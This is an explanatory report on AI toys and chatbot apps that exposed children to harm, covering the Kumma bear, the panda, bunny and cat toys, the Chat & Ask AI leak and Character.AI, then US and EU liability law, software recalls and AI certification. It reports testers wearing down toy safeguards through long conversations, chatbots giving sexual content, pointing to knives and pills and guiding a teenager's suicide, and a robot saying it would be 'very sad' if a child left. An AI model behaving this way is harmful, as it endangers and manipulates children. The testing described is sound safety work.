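An app maker can inherit a fault from the model, add one itself, or create one by combining parts that work well separately. Batteries fail in the same three ways. A supplier's cells may be contaminated, a factory may leave out the protection circuit, or an owner may plug a good battery into the wrong charger.

Who has to fix a fault depends on where it lies. Only the model provider can fix a weakness in the model, though an app maker can sometimes work around it. The app maker has to fix its own mistakes. A fault that comes from combining the model and the app may not show up until somebody tests the finished product with its users in mind.

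### The Kumma teddy bear

FoloToy sold a toy called Kumma for $99 with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model, though owners could choose others. In 2025 Murray and colleagues asked the toy about subjects most parents would want it to avoid. With GPT-4o, it told users where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that they should ask an adult. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to strike a match.

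In short conversations about sex or drugs, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it went much further. When a researcher mentioned sexual "kink", the bear listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In another conversation, it brought up sexual role play involving teachers and students, and parents and children, which the researcher had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues accepted that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions.

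Part of this fault came from the model. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Murray and colleagues saw the same weakness in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after ChatGPT gave him guidance on how to do it. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own application, so no other app maker was involved. Raine's family sued OpenAI.

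But the model doesn't explain everything. Kumma gave dangerous information when running on either GPT-4o or Mistral's model, which suggests that FoloToy had added few effective limits of its own. Curio, an American toy company, names OpenAI among the firms that may receive a child's data, and its stuffed rocket, Grok, refused most of the same questions even in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, usually kept no memory from one question to the next, which made it duller but kept users from leading it gradually towards a forbidden subject. The comparison is imperfect, because neither Curio nor Miko made clear which model its toy used.

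OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of PIRG's report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills* reported that FoloToy told PIRG it would withdraw the bear, Kumma, for a safety audit. FoloToy then switched Kumma to a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP. When PIRG retested the bear in 2026, it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The new chatbot may have helped, or FoloToy may have improved its filters.

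A toy maker can change its AI model much more easily than a power bank brand can change its cell supplier. FoloToy changed the chatbot in its Kumma bear and kept selling the same toy. This makes a faulty toy quicker to repair, but a careless maker cut off by one provider may switch to another.

### The panda, the bunny and the cat

PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, the $120 AI Panda from GoLabs and the Smart AI Bunny from Alilo, talked explicitly about sex and told users where to find dangerous household objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Daily Voice reported that both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

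Alilo markets its plastic bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot. The toy had also failed PIRG's tests in 2025. That December, Alilo told NBC News that it was carrying out a rigorous review. A year later, PIRG judged that Alilo had not changed enough.

In 2026, NBC News ran its own tests on the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat sold for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" to children aged three and up. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, the cat defined gang rape and gave graphic accounts of Soviet soldiers massacring Polish prisoners and of mass killings and rape in Myanmar. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported that the toy's chatbot was ChatGPT.

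Much of what the cat produced was ordinary history. An adult who asked a general chatbot about the same events would expect similar answers and might complain if it refused. The fault lay in putting a general model in a toy for three-year-olds. A model can't reliably identify its user as a three-year-old unless the toy maker supplies that information, and the maker also has to check that the model responds accordingly. Similarly, an adult in a strange kitchen might find the panda's list of knife drawers useful.

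In 2025, the speech software in the Miko 3 robot sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher told the robot to dance, it described a way of showing off in the game, even with the user's age set to five. Speech software often mishears names, and the chatbot gave a sensible reply to the words it received, so neither part would have looked dangerous on its own.

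Some AI toys are marketed to young children but labelled for older ones. The coalition found that many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, found toys marked 13+ whose advertising showed children aged three to eight. Another listing offered three-year-olds a plush bunny that worked with ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13. It isn't clear why sellers choose these age settings, but a higher age could help a listing pass an automatic check.

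### Faults that app makers added

Some of PIRG's findings had little to do with the language model. Ropet's robotic pet, the Kamomo, unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in Minor Mode, which Ropet says prevents new photographs. The pet and Curio's rocket also listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on.

The Miko 3 robot gave users "gems" for every day they played with it. When a researcher asked how it would feel if they left, it replied that it would be "very sad". Miko designed the gems, but the sad replies could have come from the robot's instructions or from the model's default behavior. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that PIRG found in 2026 that the robot was less likely to protest when a conversation ended. Owners could also turn the chatbot off.

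The largest case was a data exposure at Chat & Ask AI, a "wrapper", meaning an app that adds little more than an interface and some settings to other companies' models. It lets users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and claims more than 50 million users. An independent security researcher who goes by Harry found that he could read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*.

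The app stored its data with Firebase, a Google service for app developers. The developer's configuration let almost anyone register as an "authenticated" user and read other people's files. These held full chat histories, the name each user had given the chatbot and the model they had chosen. Harry analysed a sample of about 60,000 users and a million messages. Some people had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or how to make methamphetamine.

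The developer, Codeway, had also exposed data from its other apps, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). James Wickett, who runs the security company DryRun Security, said in Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* that this was a familiar mistake, not a new kind of attack. A safer model would not have prevented the leak. But the chatbot probably made it more harmful, because people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a shopping app.

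### Character.AI

Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, doesn't quite belong with the other cases because it trained its own models. PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America tested five of its therapist characters. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice, according to the federation's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots*. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* rated social AI companions in general an unacceptable risk for minors.

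A company that trains its own model can still put it to a use that needs more care than the company has taken. Character.AI controlled both the model and the application, so unlike firms that build on another company's model, it could not blame a supplier or switch to a different one.

### Sorting the cases

| Product | Fault | Most likely source | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma bear | Sexual and dangerous answers | Combination, plus a weakness inherited from the model | PIRG |
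| GoLabs panda and Alilo bunny | Sexual and dangerous answers | Combination, probably plus a similar inherited weakness | PIRG |
| Contixo cat | Graphic accounts of atrocities | Combination | NBC News |
| Miko 3 robot | Talk of a violent game after mishearing its name | Combination | PIRG |
| Ropet pet | Photographs in a mode meant to prevent them | App maker | PIRG |
| Chat & Ask AI | Private messages open to strangers | App maker | An independent researcher |

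No case in the table was caused by the model alone. The most likely examples of purely model-caused problems are minor ones that NBC News found, such as toys that had trouble spelling "apple". Toys that switched from English to Mandarin without warning may be another example, though a maker's settings could also cause that.

This pattern partly reflects who did the testing. PIRG and NBC News bought toys and asked them questions unsuitable for children, so they were bound to find faults that depend on the user being a child. A fault in a popular model would affect many applications at once, but someone testing one toy at a time could easily mistake it for a fault in that toy.

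### How often the tests found faults

The tests cover very few products. PIRG bought four toys for its main 2025 report and could fully test only three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. Common Sense Media assessed three toys, Curio's Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, in January 2026. More than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children and included material about drugs, sex and risky activities (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). Common Sense Media (2026) advised against AI toys for children aged five and under.

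That failure rate depends on the questions. Testers who ask about drugs and knives will get more bad answers than a child who asks for a story, so the quarter of test responses that were bad doesn't show how often children hear bad answers. Testers may also miss faults because the same toy can answer the same question differently each time, whereas two identical hoverboards should give similar results when a laboratory overcharges them. To learn how often a toy fails, testers would have to repeat each question many times, in short and long conversations.

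The largest reported sample is also the least certain. Intelligibberish's *Chat & Ask AI Leaked 300 Million Messages From 25 Million Users* (2026), published on a small website, reports that Harry tested 198 AI apps and found the same kind of exposure in 196 of them. It is unclear how he chose the apps. If he picked ones that already looked careless, the 99% rate is as poor a guide to AI apps in general as UL's 99% failure rate for known counterfeit adapters was to all phone chargers. Still, 196 exposed apps would be a serious problem even if every other app in the app stores were secure.

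### What stopped the products

OpenAI intervened in the Kumma case. Retailers did so in most of the others, usually after a journalist or campaigner had contacted them. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the Contixo cat from their online stores when NBC News asked about it. Walmart told Giella that it blocks children's AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements. If Walmart was already doing this, it had failed to block the cat.

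On November 23, 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. By December 2 Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Alilo, Contixo, Curio, GoLabs, Miko and Ropet, according to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter. Amazon said brands now needed its approval before selling AI toys and had to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Rachel Franz of Fairplay said Amazon had missed a few toys and eBay had not taken similar action.

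Amazon removed better products along with worse ones, as happened with hoverboards in December 2015. It removed Miko's toys even though, as the company pointed out, PIRG's 2026 report had named Miko's platform as having the most consistent safety guardrails. Removing toys this way was easier for Amazon than judging each one, and reasonable as a temporary measure, but it gives makers little reward for taking care. California and New York have also passed temporary bans on some of these toys, starting in 2027.

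### The missing record of harm

Adults ran the tests, so the results show what a toy can produce but not what happened to any child. Harm from ordinary toys is better recorded. Murray and colleagues estimated that at least 150,000 deaths and emergency-room injuries a year among US children aged 14 and under are linked to toys. In the first half of 2025, the CPSC issued 498 notices for toys that broke safety rules, such as the limits on lead.

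No equivalent figures exist for AI applications. If a child burned a hand after a toy explained how to light a match, the hospital would record a burn and probably never learn that the toy was involved. Teresa Murray told NYPIRG (2025), PIRG's New York affiliate, that parents know at once when a toy breaks but may not know when a chatbot has had a bad conversation with their child. Harm to a child's friendships or emotional development would take years to appear and be hard to trace to one product.

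R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's work on AI toys, said in a statement published by Fairplay that "we have practically no idea" how companies test the toys before release. She thought more diligent makers could easily have spotted many of the problems PIRG found.

Chat & Ask AI had kept complete histories of its users' conversations, including requests for help with suicide, which is more evidence than a burnt hoverboard leaves. OpenAI also monitors its services for breaches of its rules. App makers and model providers could use such records to count many dangerous conversations, with suitable protection for privacy, although they couldn't see what users did afterwards. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. Most of the companies that build toys on those chatbots have received no such order.

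## Does product safety law reach AI applications?

American product safety law covers an AI toy, but probably not an AI app on a phone. Even with toys, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) intends to act only on risks of physical injury. Lawsuits have gone further. In 2025, a federal court in Florida accepted that a chatbot app can count as a product. European law is broader. A new directive makes companies liable for defective software they put on the market after December 9, 2026, though the strictest requirements of the EU's AI Act do not start until December 2027.

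### Software under the Consumer Product Safety Act

The Congressional Research Service notes that the CPSC's authority depends largely on the definition of a "consumer product". The definition in Title 15 of the U.S. Code describes a consumer product as an "article" and does not mention software.

The Consumer Product Safety Act arguably covers apps. Its definition of a consumer product includes articles that consumers get for their "personal use, consumption or enjoyment" as well as those they buy, so being free would not exclude an app. Software is also not among the exclusions Congress listed. But an "article" is ordinarily a physical thing, and the Act's rules on imports, labels and repairs are written for physical things. No court appears to have settled whether the Act covers apps.

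CPSC staff wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) that no statute authorises the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but that products with AI built into them fall within its authority. The commissioners had not reviewed that report. Staff had earlier taken a similar view of internet-connected devices in the *Status Report to the Commission on the Internet of Things*, calling the Internet of Things "an enabling technology" and not a consumer product.

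A chatbot in a teddy bear is therefore easier to regulate than the same chatbot on a phone. The bear is an article, so the CPSC can seek its recall whether the fault is in the stitching or the software. With an app, the only article is the phone, and its manufacturer usually had nothing to do with the chatbot. The CPSC could also argue that a model is a "component part" of the toy that depends on it. That would bring the model provider under the agency's authority, but the model runs on the provider's computers and is never sold in shops or shipped through ports. The agency does not seem to have tried this argument.

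### The CPSC's position on AI toys

In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair* (2026), delivered on February 16, acting CPSC chairman Peter Feldman said that the agency "is not a content regulator" and has no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm. He said it also has no authority over physical harm unless a product's "physical characteristics or operation" are the proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the injury for the law to assign responsibility.

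On this view, the CPSC can recall a talking bear whose battery overheats. A bear that explains how to strike a match is a harder case, because the match causes the burn. Feldman's wording suggests that the agency would not treat talking as part of the bear's operation, though someone could argue that it is.

The Act is less clear than Feldman suggested. It defines a "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, without using the word "physical". Severe depression could arguably be a serious illness. Feldman's best argument is that the agency had always taken its mission to mean physical injury, so a change would be a "novel expansion" that might exceed its powers. That is a reasonable prediction of how a court might react, but the text does not require that result.

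Feldman also said the agency's data showed no real-world injuries to children from AI in toys. This is weak reassurance, because injury records are unlikely to cover a toy's conversations. He reminded makers that they must report harm and asked the industry to develop its own standards.

An AI toy has to meet the mandatory federal toy standard. Makers cannot easily avoid the testing rules for children's products by printing a higher age on the box. A children's product is one intended mainly for children aged 12 or under, and the maker's label counts only if it is reasonable. The CPSC also considers how the firm advertises the toy. A plush bunny with a 16+ label and a three-year-old in its advertisement would probably still count as a children's product. But the required tests look for hazards such as lead and small parts, so a toy that talks about sex can still pass them.

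Some politicians and officials want the government to do more. In January 2026, three senators asked Feldman to protect children from AI products, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. Mary Boyle, one of the commissioners whom President Trump removed in 2025, had earlier argued in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* that the agency should identify risks from AI products and help set standards before harm became widespread.

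The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. This authority does not depend on the product being an "article", so the FTC can act against a phone app as well as a toy. In March, two senators asked it to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing age-inappropriate AI toys to parents, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Senator Duckworth's office.

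### Chatbots in court

Product liability law lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product. Under strict liability, they do not have to prove that the maker was careless. Software companies have often argued that they provide services or information, which strict liability does not cover.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the owner of Character.AI, in Florida, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had become attached to a character on the app before he died by suicide in 2024. The company replied that its app was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment protected what its characters wrote.

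Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of the defendants' arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) on May 21, 2025. Florida courts take their definition of a product partly from a standard legal reference work, whose examples are physical objects such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products, and one appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida court held in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where an injured person claimed that the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. That claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

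Conway applied the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age check, no way to report problems and no setting to exclude indecent content. Garcia also objected to characters that imitated human habits, such as stuttering.

Design defects are easy to separate from ideas when the complaint is a missing age check, but much harder when it is a chatbot's answers. If a toy tells a child where to find the knives, the harm comes from words, but the maker could have added a filter to block them. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A lawyer could say the same of almost any harmful answer, which would leave little of the exception for ideas. Other judges may hesitate to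 go that far.

The ruling was also preliminary. Conway had to assume Garcia's factual claims were true and decided only that the case could continue. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, so the free speech defence remained open. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs false hope or encourage so many lawsuits that they destroy the AI industry.

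Conway also let the product liability claims against Google go ahead, Futurism reported. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* examines whether a company like Google can be liable as the maker of a component, in this case the language model. If courts accept that idea, a model provider would be in a similar position to a battery cell supplier. But Google's ties to Character.AI were unusually close. The founders had worked on language models at Google, which later licensed their company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired them. A provider that only sells access to its model could argue that it had no part in designing the app.

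In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other cases continue. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI and that courts had refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A North Carolina couple sued Google over the Gemini chatbot on their 13-year-old daughter's school laptop (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

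These defendants are large companies with their own models, so the suits do not show how a court would divide responsibility between a small app maker and the firm whose model it uses.

### State laws and the attorneys general

California regulates companion chatbots directly, whether or not they count as products. Under SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, operators must tell users they are talking to an AI, remind children of this every three hours, and have a procedure for responding to talk of self-harm. People who can show that a violation injured them may sue, according to TechInformed.

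*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed more bills on children and technology in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. One of them, SB 867, bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots until January 1, 2031, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The ban starts on January 1, 2027, and covers toys for children under 16. The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1. Its sponsor's California State Senate office described it as a pause to give lawmakers time to modernise the rules.

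California has told toy makers plainly that they cannot sell these products for now. This pause avoids the problem that hoverboard makers faced in February 2016, when the CPSC asked them to comply with a standard that no board had yet passed. But the ban also covers toys that refuse to answer dangerous questions, so their makers lose sales that might have paid for better safeguards. Some sellers already list plush toys with age settings of 16 to 18 and may claim that the ban does not apply to them.

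New Jersey legislators have proposed treating chatbots as products and making their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

State attorneys general have also used their consumer protection and criminal laws to press AI companies. On December 9, 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). They were concerned about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. Inside Investigator quotes their warning that encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself an offence in many states.

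The letter borrowed several ideas from product safety. Its requests included safety tests, independent audits, permanent on-screen warnings and recall procedures with "provable track records of success", according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). Few AI companies could have shown such a record, because hardly anyone had defined what recalling a chatbot means. The letter did not order anything and went mainly to large companies, not to the many small firms that build on their models. Its main effect may be in later lawsuits, where recipients would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned them.

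### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Hawley's office. People could sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a system that was unreasonably dangerous when sold, according to PolicyRisk's *S2937*. A breach of a safety law would count as a defect.

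The bill also divides responsibility between the developer and the "deployer", the firm that puts the system to use. A deployer could be liable for misusing a system or changing it without permission. Otherwise, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. This would help people like the Fox family, whose hoverboard seller could not pay for the fire that destroyed their house. But it could also make small app makers less careful if they expect a large model provider to pay. A toy maker's liability, for example, would depend largely on whether courts counted its own instructions and settings as an unauthorised change.

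The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, which Barnes & Thornburg says could raise due process concerns. Two more senators signed on to it in March 2026, but it was still in the Judiciary Committee by the middle of the year, according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have since pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, out of concern about rogue AI agents.

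### Safety rules in the European Union

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, defines a product as any "item" that consumers are likely to use, whether or not it is connected to other items. The definition does not name software, so it is debatable whether it covers an app supplied on its own. It clearly covers a connected toy, and companies assessing the toy's safety must consider its cybersecurity and any ability to learn or change. The regulation's introductory text also mentions risks to mental health, especially for children, a kind of harm that Feldman placed outside the CPSC's authority.

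The EU has also replaced its toy law with the Toy Safety Regulation, which requires makers to consider children's mental health as well as physical dangers. Every toy will need a digital product passport, an online record that customs officers and buyers can check. The regulation does not apply until August 1, 2030, so a boom in AI toys could run for several years under the older directive.

Under the EU's AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve one of the sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or judging whether someone should get a loan. Or it may be a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device or a toy, or be such a product itself. In that second case, the product law must also require an outside body to assess the product. A chatbot that only tells stories in a toy might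 therefore not count as high-risk.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the listed purposes, providers do this assessment themselves. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed purposes and August 2027 for regulated products, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively.

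Most companion apps and chatbot wrappers fall outside the high-risk group. Their providers still have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and the Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither rule requires testing before a chatbot goes on sale.

### The new European liability directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, whether it is built into a device or delivered over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

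An injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. Compensation can cover physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data. Courts can presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or if the company refused to disclose relevant evidence. The presumption about undisclosed evidence could matter a great deal for chatbots, because the company usually holds the conversation records and test results.

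The claimant can sue both the company that sold the finished product and the maker of a defective component. For an AI toy, these could be the toy maker and the model provider. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer can be liable, and in some circumstances so can an online marketplace that appears to be the seller. Megan Fox's family had no comparable claim against Amazon in Tennessee.

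The directive has a limit similar to Conway's. It does not count information as a product, so it does not cover an ebook with bad advice. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is information or a sign of defective software.

### When an app maker takes on a provider's duties

Under the AI Act, a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is that system's provider, even if another firm trained the model. A toy maker that adds OpenAI's model to a teddy bear is therefore the provider of the bear's chatbot, while OpenAI remains the provider of the model.

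The app maker's duties grow if it changes the purpose of the system. A firm that sells a general chatbot as a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not altered the model. It also becomes the provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider normally has to cooperate, for example by supplying technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

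A separate test decides when a firm becomes responsible for the model itself. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a firm that trains an existing model further (often called fine-tuning) generally counts as a new model provider only if this training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm would have to use more than 10²⁵. Hardly any app maker will come close, and those that only give the model written instructions do no training.

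The rules leave a gap because an app maker can weaken a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, or even careless instructions, without becoming responsible for the model. The app maker is still responsible for its own product under the liability directive and any rules for that kind of product.

### What it means to recall software

Recalling software, unlike recalling a hoverboard, doesn't require removing an object from people's homes. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system as well as returning it to its provider. American consumer law has no equivalent definition, though car makers already carry out recalls remotely. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent the remedy as a software update.

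For an AI application, four measures could do the work of a recall.

| Measure | Who could order it in the US | Who could order it in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Forced update | The CPSC for a toy with a physical hazard; a court, or the FTC through its orders, for an app | National market surveillance authorities |
| Loss of access to the model | A court; otherwise the model provider decides under its contract | National authorities for a high-risk or otherwise dangerous system; the European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model |
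| Removal from app stores or shops | A court; the CPSC can stop sales of a hazardous toy; otherwise the stores decide | National authorities |
| Notice to users | The CPSC for a toy; a court or the FTC for an app | National authorities |

A forced update is closest to a repair. The app maker changes the instructions, the filter or the model, and every connected device gets the new version. This can reach far more customers than a postal recall like Romoss's, but it can add new faults and only works if the maker is still in business. It can also destroy evidence. Speakers at a 2021 CPSC forum warned that products that change over time are hard to evaluate after an incident, so a regulator would need the company to keep the old version.

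Cutting off access to the model works fastest, and a provider can do it without an order, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. This stops every product on the app maker's account, including any safe ones. It does not work when the app maker runs an openly available model on its own computers. The effect may also not last, since FoloToy switched to another provider.

App stores can stop new downloads, but the app usually stays on phones that already have it. Shops have the same limitation. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew listings after a watchdog's report, but this did not change the toys children already had.

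Notifying users should be easier with software than with chargers, because most apps have an email address or account for each customer. It is also the only one of these measures that helps after a leak like Chat & Ask AI's, since an update can't retrieve messages that strangers have already copied.

Parents may also want their money back, because a bear whose chatbot no longer works is safe but is not the toy they paid for. When a company recalls a product under the EU's safety regulation, it must usually let buyers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. In the United States, the CPSC could seek refunds for a toy that posed a physical hazard. If the toy's only fault was talking about sex, parents would depend on the shop, the maker, the FTC or their state's consumer law.

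## What do today's AI certificates test?

Most AI certificates cover a company's documents and procedures more than how its product behaves in conversation. UL Solutions certifies AI products under UL 3115 largely by reading what the maker submits, and no AI toy or consumer chatbot appears to have received a UL 3115 certificate by early December 2026. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, whatever it sells. AIUC-1, a scheme for business software, does include thousands of test conversations. Campaigners and reviewers test AI toys by talking to them, but usually after the toys go on sale.

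### UL 3115

UL Solutions published UL 3115 on October 31, 2025, and announced certification under it three days later. UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, as UL 2272 was for most of 2016. According to UL Solutions (2025), it covers robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs), reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. A product that meets the criteria may carry the UL Mark.

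The same criteria apply to a robot vacuum cleaner, an energy system or a toy, alongside any ordinary safety standard for that product. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, assessors look at how the maker collects data, documents the system, manages it over its life and keeps people in control of it. They then judge whether the safety measures suit the product's intended use and risks. This takes more judgement than testing whether a hoverboard battery catches fire, because nobody can measure in the same way whether a system is transparent enough.

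It is not entirely clear how much testing UL does. In a May 2026 interview that UL Solutions published, its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said the company was delivering these services "entirely through document review", but he also said that it tests how a system responds under different conditions. UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* describes a document review, an audit, demonstrations that assessors watched, tests that the customer ran, and stress tests. These accounts are consistent if UL mostly reads about or watches the customer's tests. The result would then depend heavily on whether the customer chose hard tests.

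UL Solutions awarded the first two certificates in March 2026. One went to Qcells for an AI agent that forecasts a data centre's energy needs and proposes how to meet them, and the other to Omniconn for a platform that helps run large buildings (UL Solutions, 2026). In both systems, a human operator reviews the AI's recommendations. UL's assessors checked that Qcells' agent had approval steps, records of each recommendation and a way to undo changes. For Omniconn's platform, they examined reliability, cybersecurity and whether operators could understand and override the AI, according to UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations*.

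Those checks make sense for a building engineer but are hard to apply to a toy, because a three-year-old cannot review an answer and no adult approves each reply before the toy speaks it. The first certificates are therefore a poor guide to how UL would assess a talking bear.

Slone stressed monitoring and recertification because AI systems change. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), a certificate expires automatically after three years. How much that protects users depends on how often UL checks the product during that time and whether the maker reports changes to it.

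UL Solutions also sells advice on developing AI products. It will not provide both consultancy and certification to some medical device customers, to avoid a conflict of interest. It advertises both to AI companies without mentioning a similar restriction. If an AI company can buy both, assessors may judge work that their colleagues recommended.

Work has begun on turning the Outline into a consensus standard. CPSC's *UL 3115* (2026) announced that agency staff would join the technical committee's first meeting on June 9. CPSC staff are also following two projects more closely related to toys. An ASTM group on connected products was reviewing proposals for AI safety plans in August, according to CPSC's *ASTM F15.75 F3463 Subcommittee on Connected Products* (2026). CPSC's *UL Research Institutes Digital Safety Research Institute Discussion* (2026) covers the other, a project to test chatbots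 at UL Research Institutes. Neither project offers a certificate yet.

### AIUC-1 and its insurance

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that links certification to insurance. Co-founder Rune Kvist compared the idea to car crash tests, telling Fortune (2025) that independent bodies rather than Toyota run those tests. The scheme covers AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering a company's phone calls.

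Certification has two parts. Auditors examine the company's policies and controls, as the British standards body BSI does under its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Testers also try to make the agent misbehave, running what the assurance firm LRQA describes as thousands of simulations every quarter. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside testers must check at least every three months for problems including high-risk advice, offensive content, deception and answers outside the agent's job. The company must also monitor the agent and send high-risk outputs to a person for review.

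ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get insurance for its voice agents on the basis of an AIUC-1 certificate. It put the agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories but did not include a pass rate in its announcement. The policy covers losses such as those caused when an agent gives a customer wrong information.

An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to want accurate tests, as Hartford Steam Boiler did when it inspected boilers. That reason is weaker when nobody traces the harm to the product. If a toy chatbot has a bad conversation with a child and the parents never find out, the insurer receives no claim and doesn't learn about the risk.

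ElevenLabs advertises that agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer got a certificate for a property enquiry agent in four weeks. This saves small companies a lot of work, but a fault in the shared part could affect every agent that relies on it, much as Apex's cells affected several brands of power bank. The early adopters that LRQA names are business software companies, so AIUC-1 has not yet reached the small toy makers in the current boom.

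### Certificates for a company's procedures

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which a company develops and uses AI. An auditor might check who approves a new model, how the company assesses risks and how it handles complaints. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) states that the certificate does not cover any product, output or application, so a certified company could still sell a toy bear that talks about knives.

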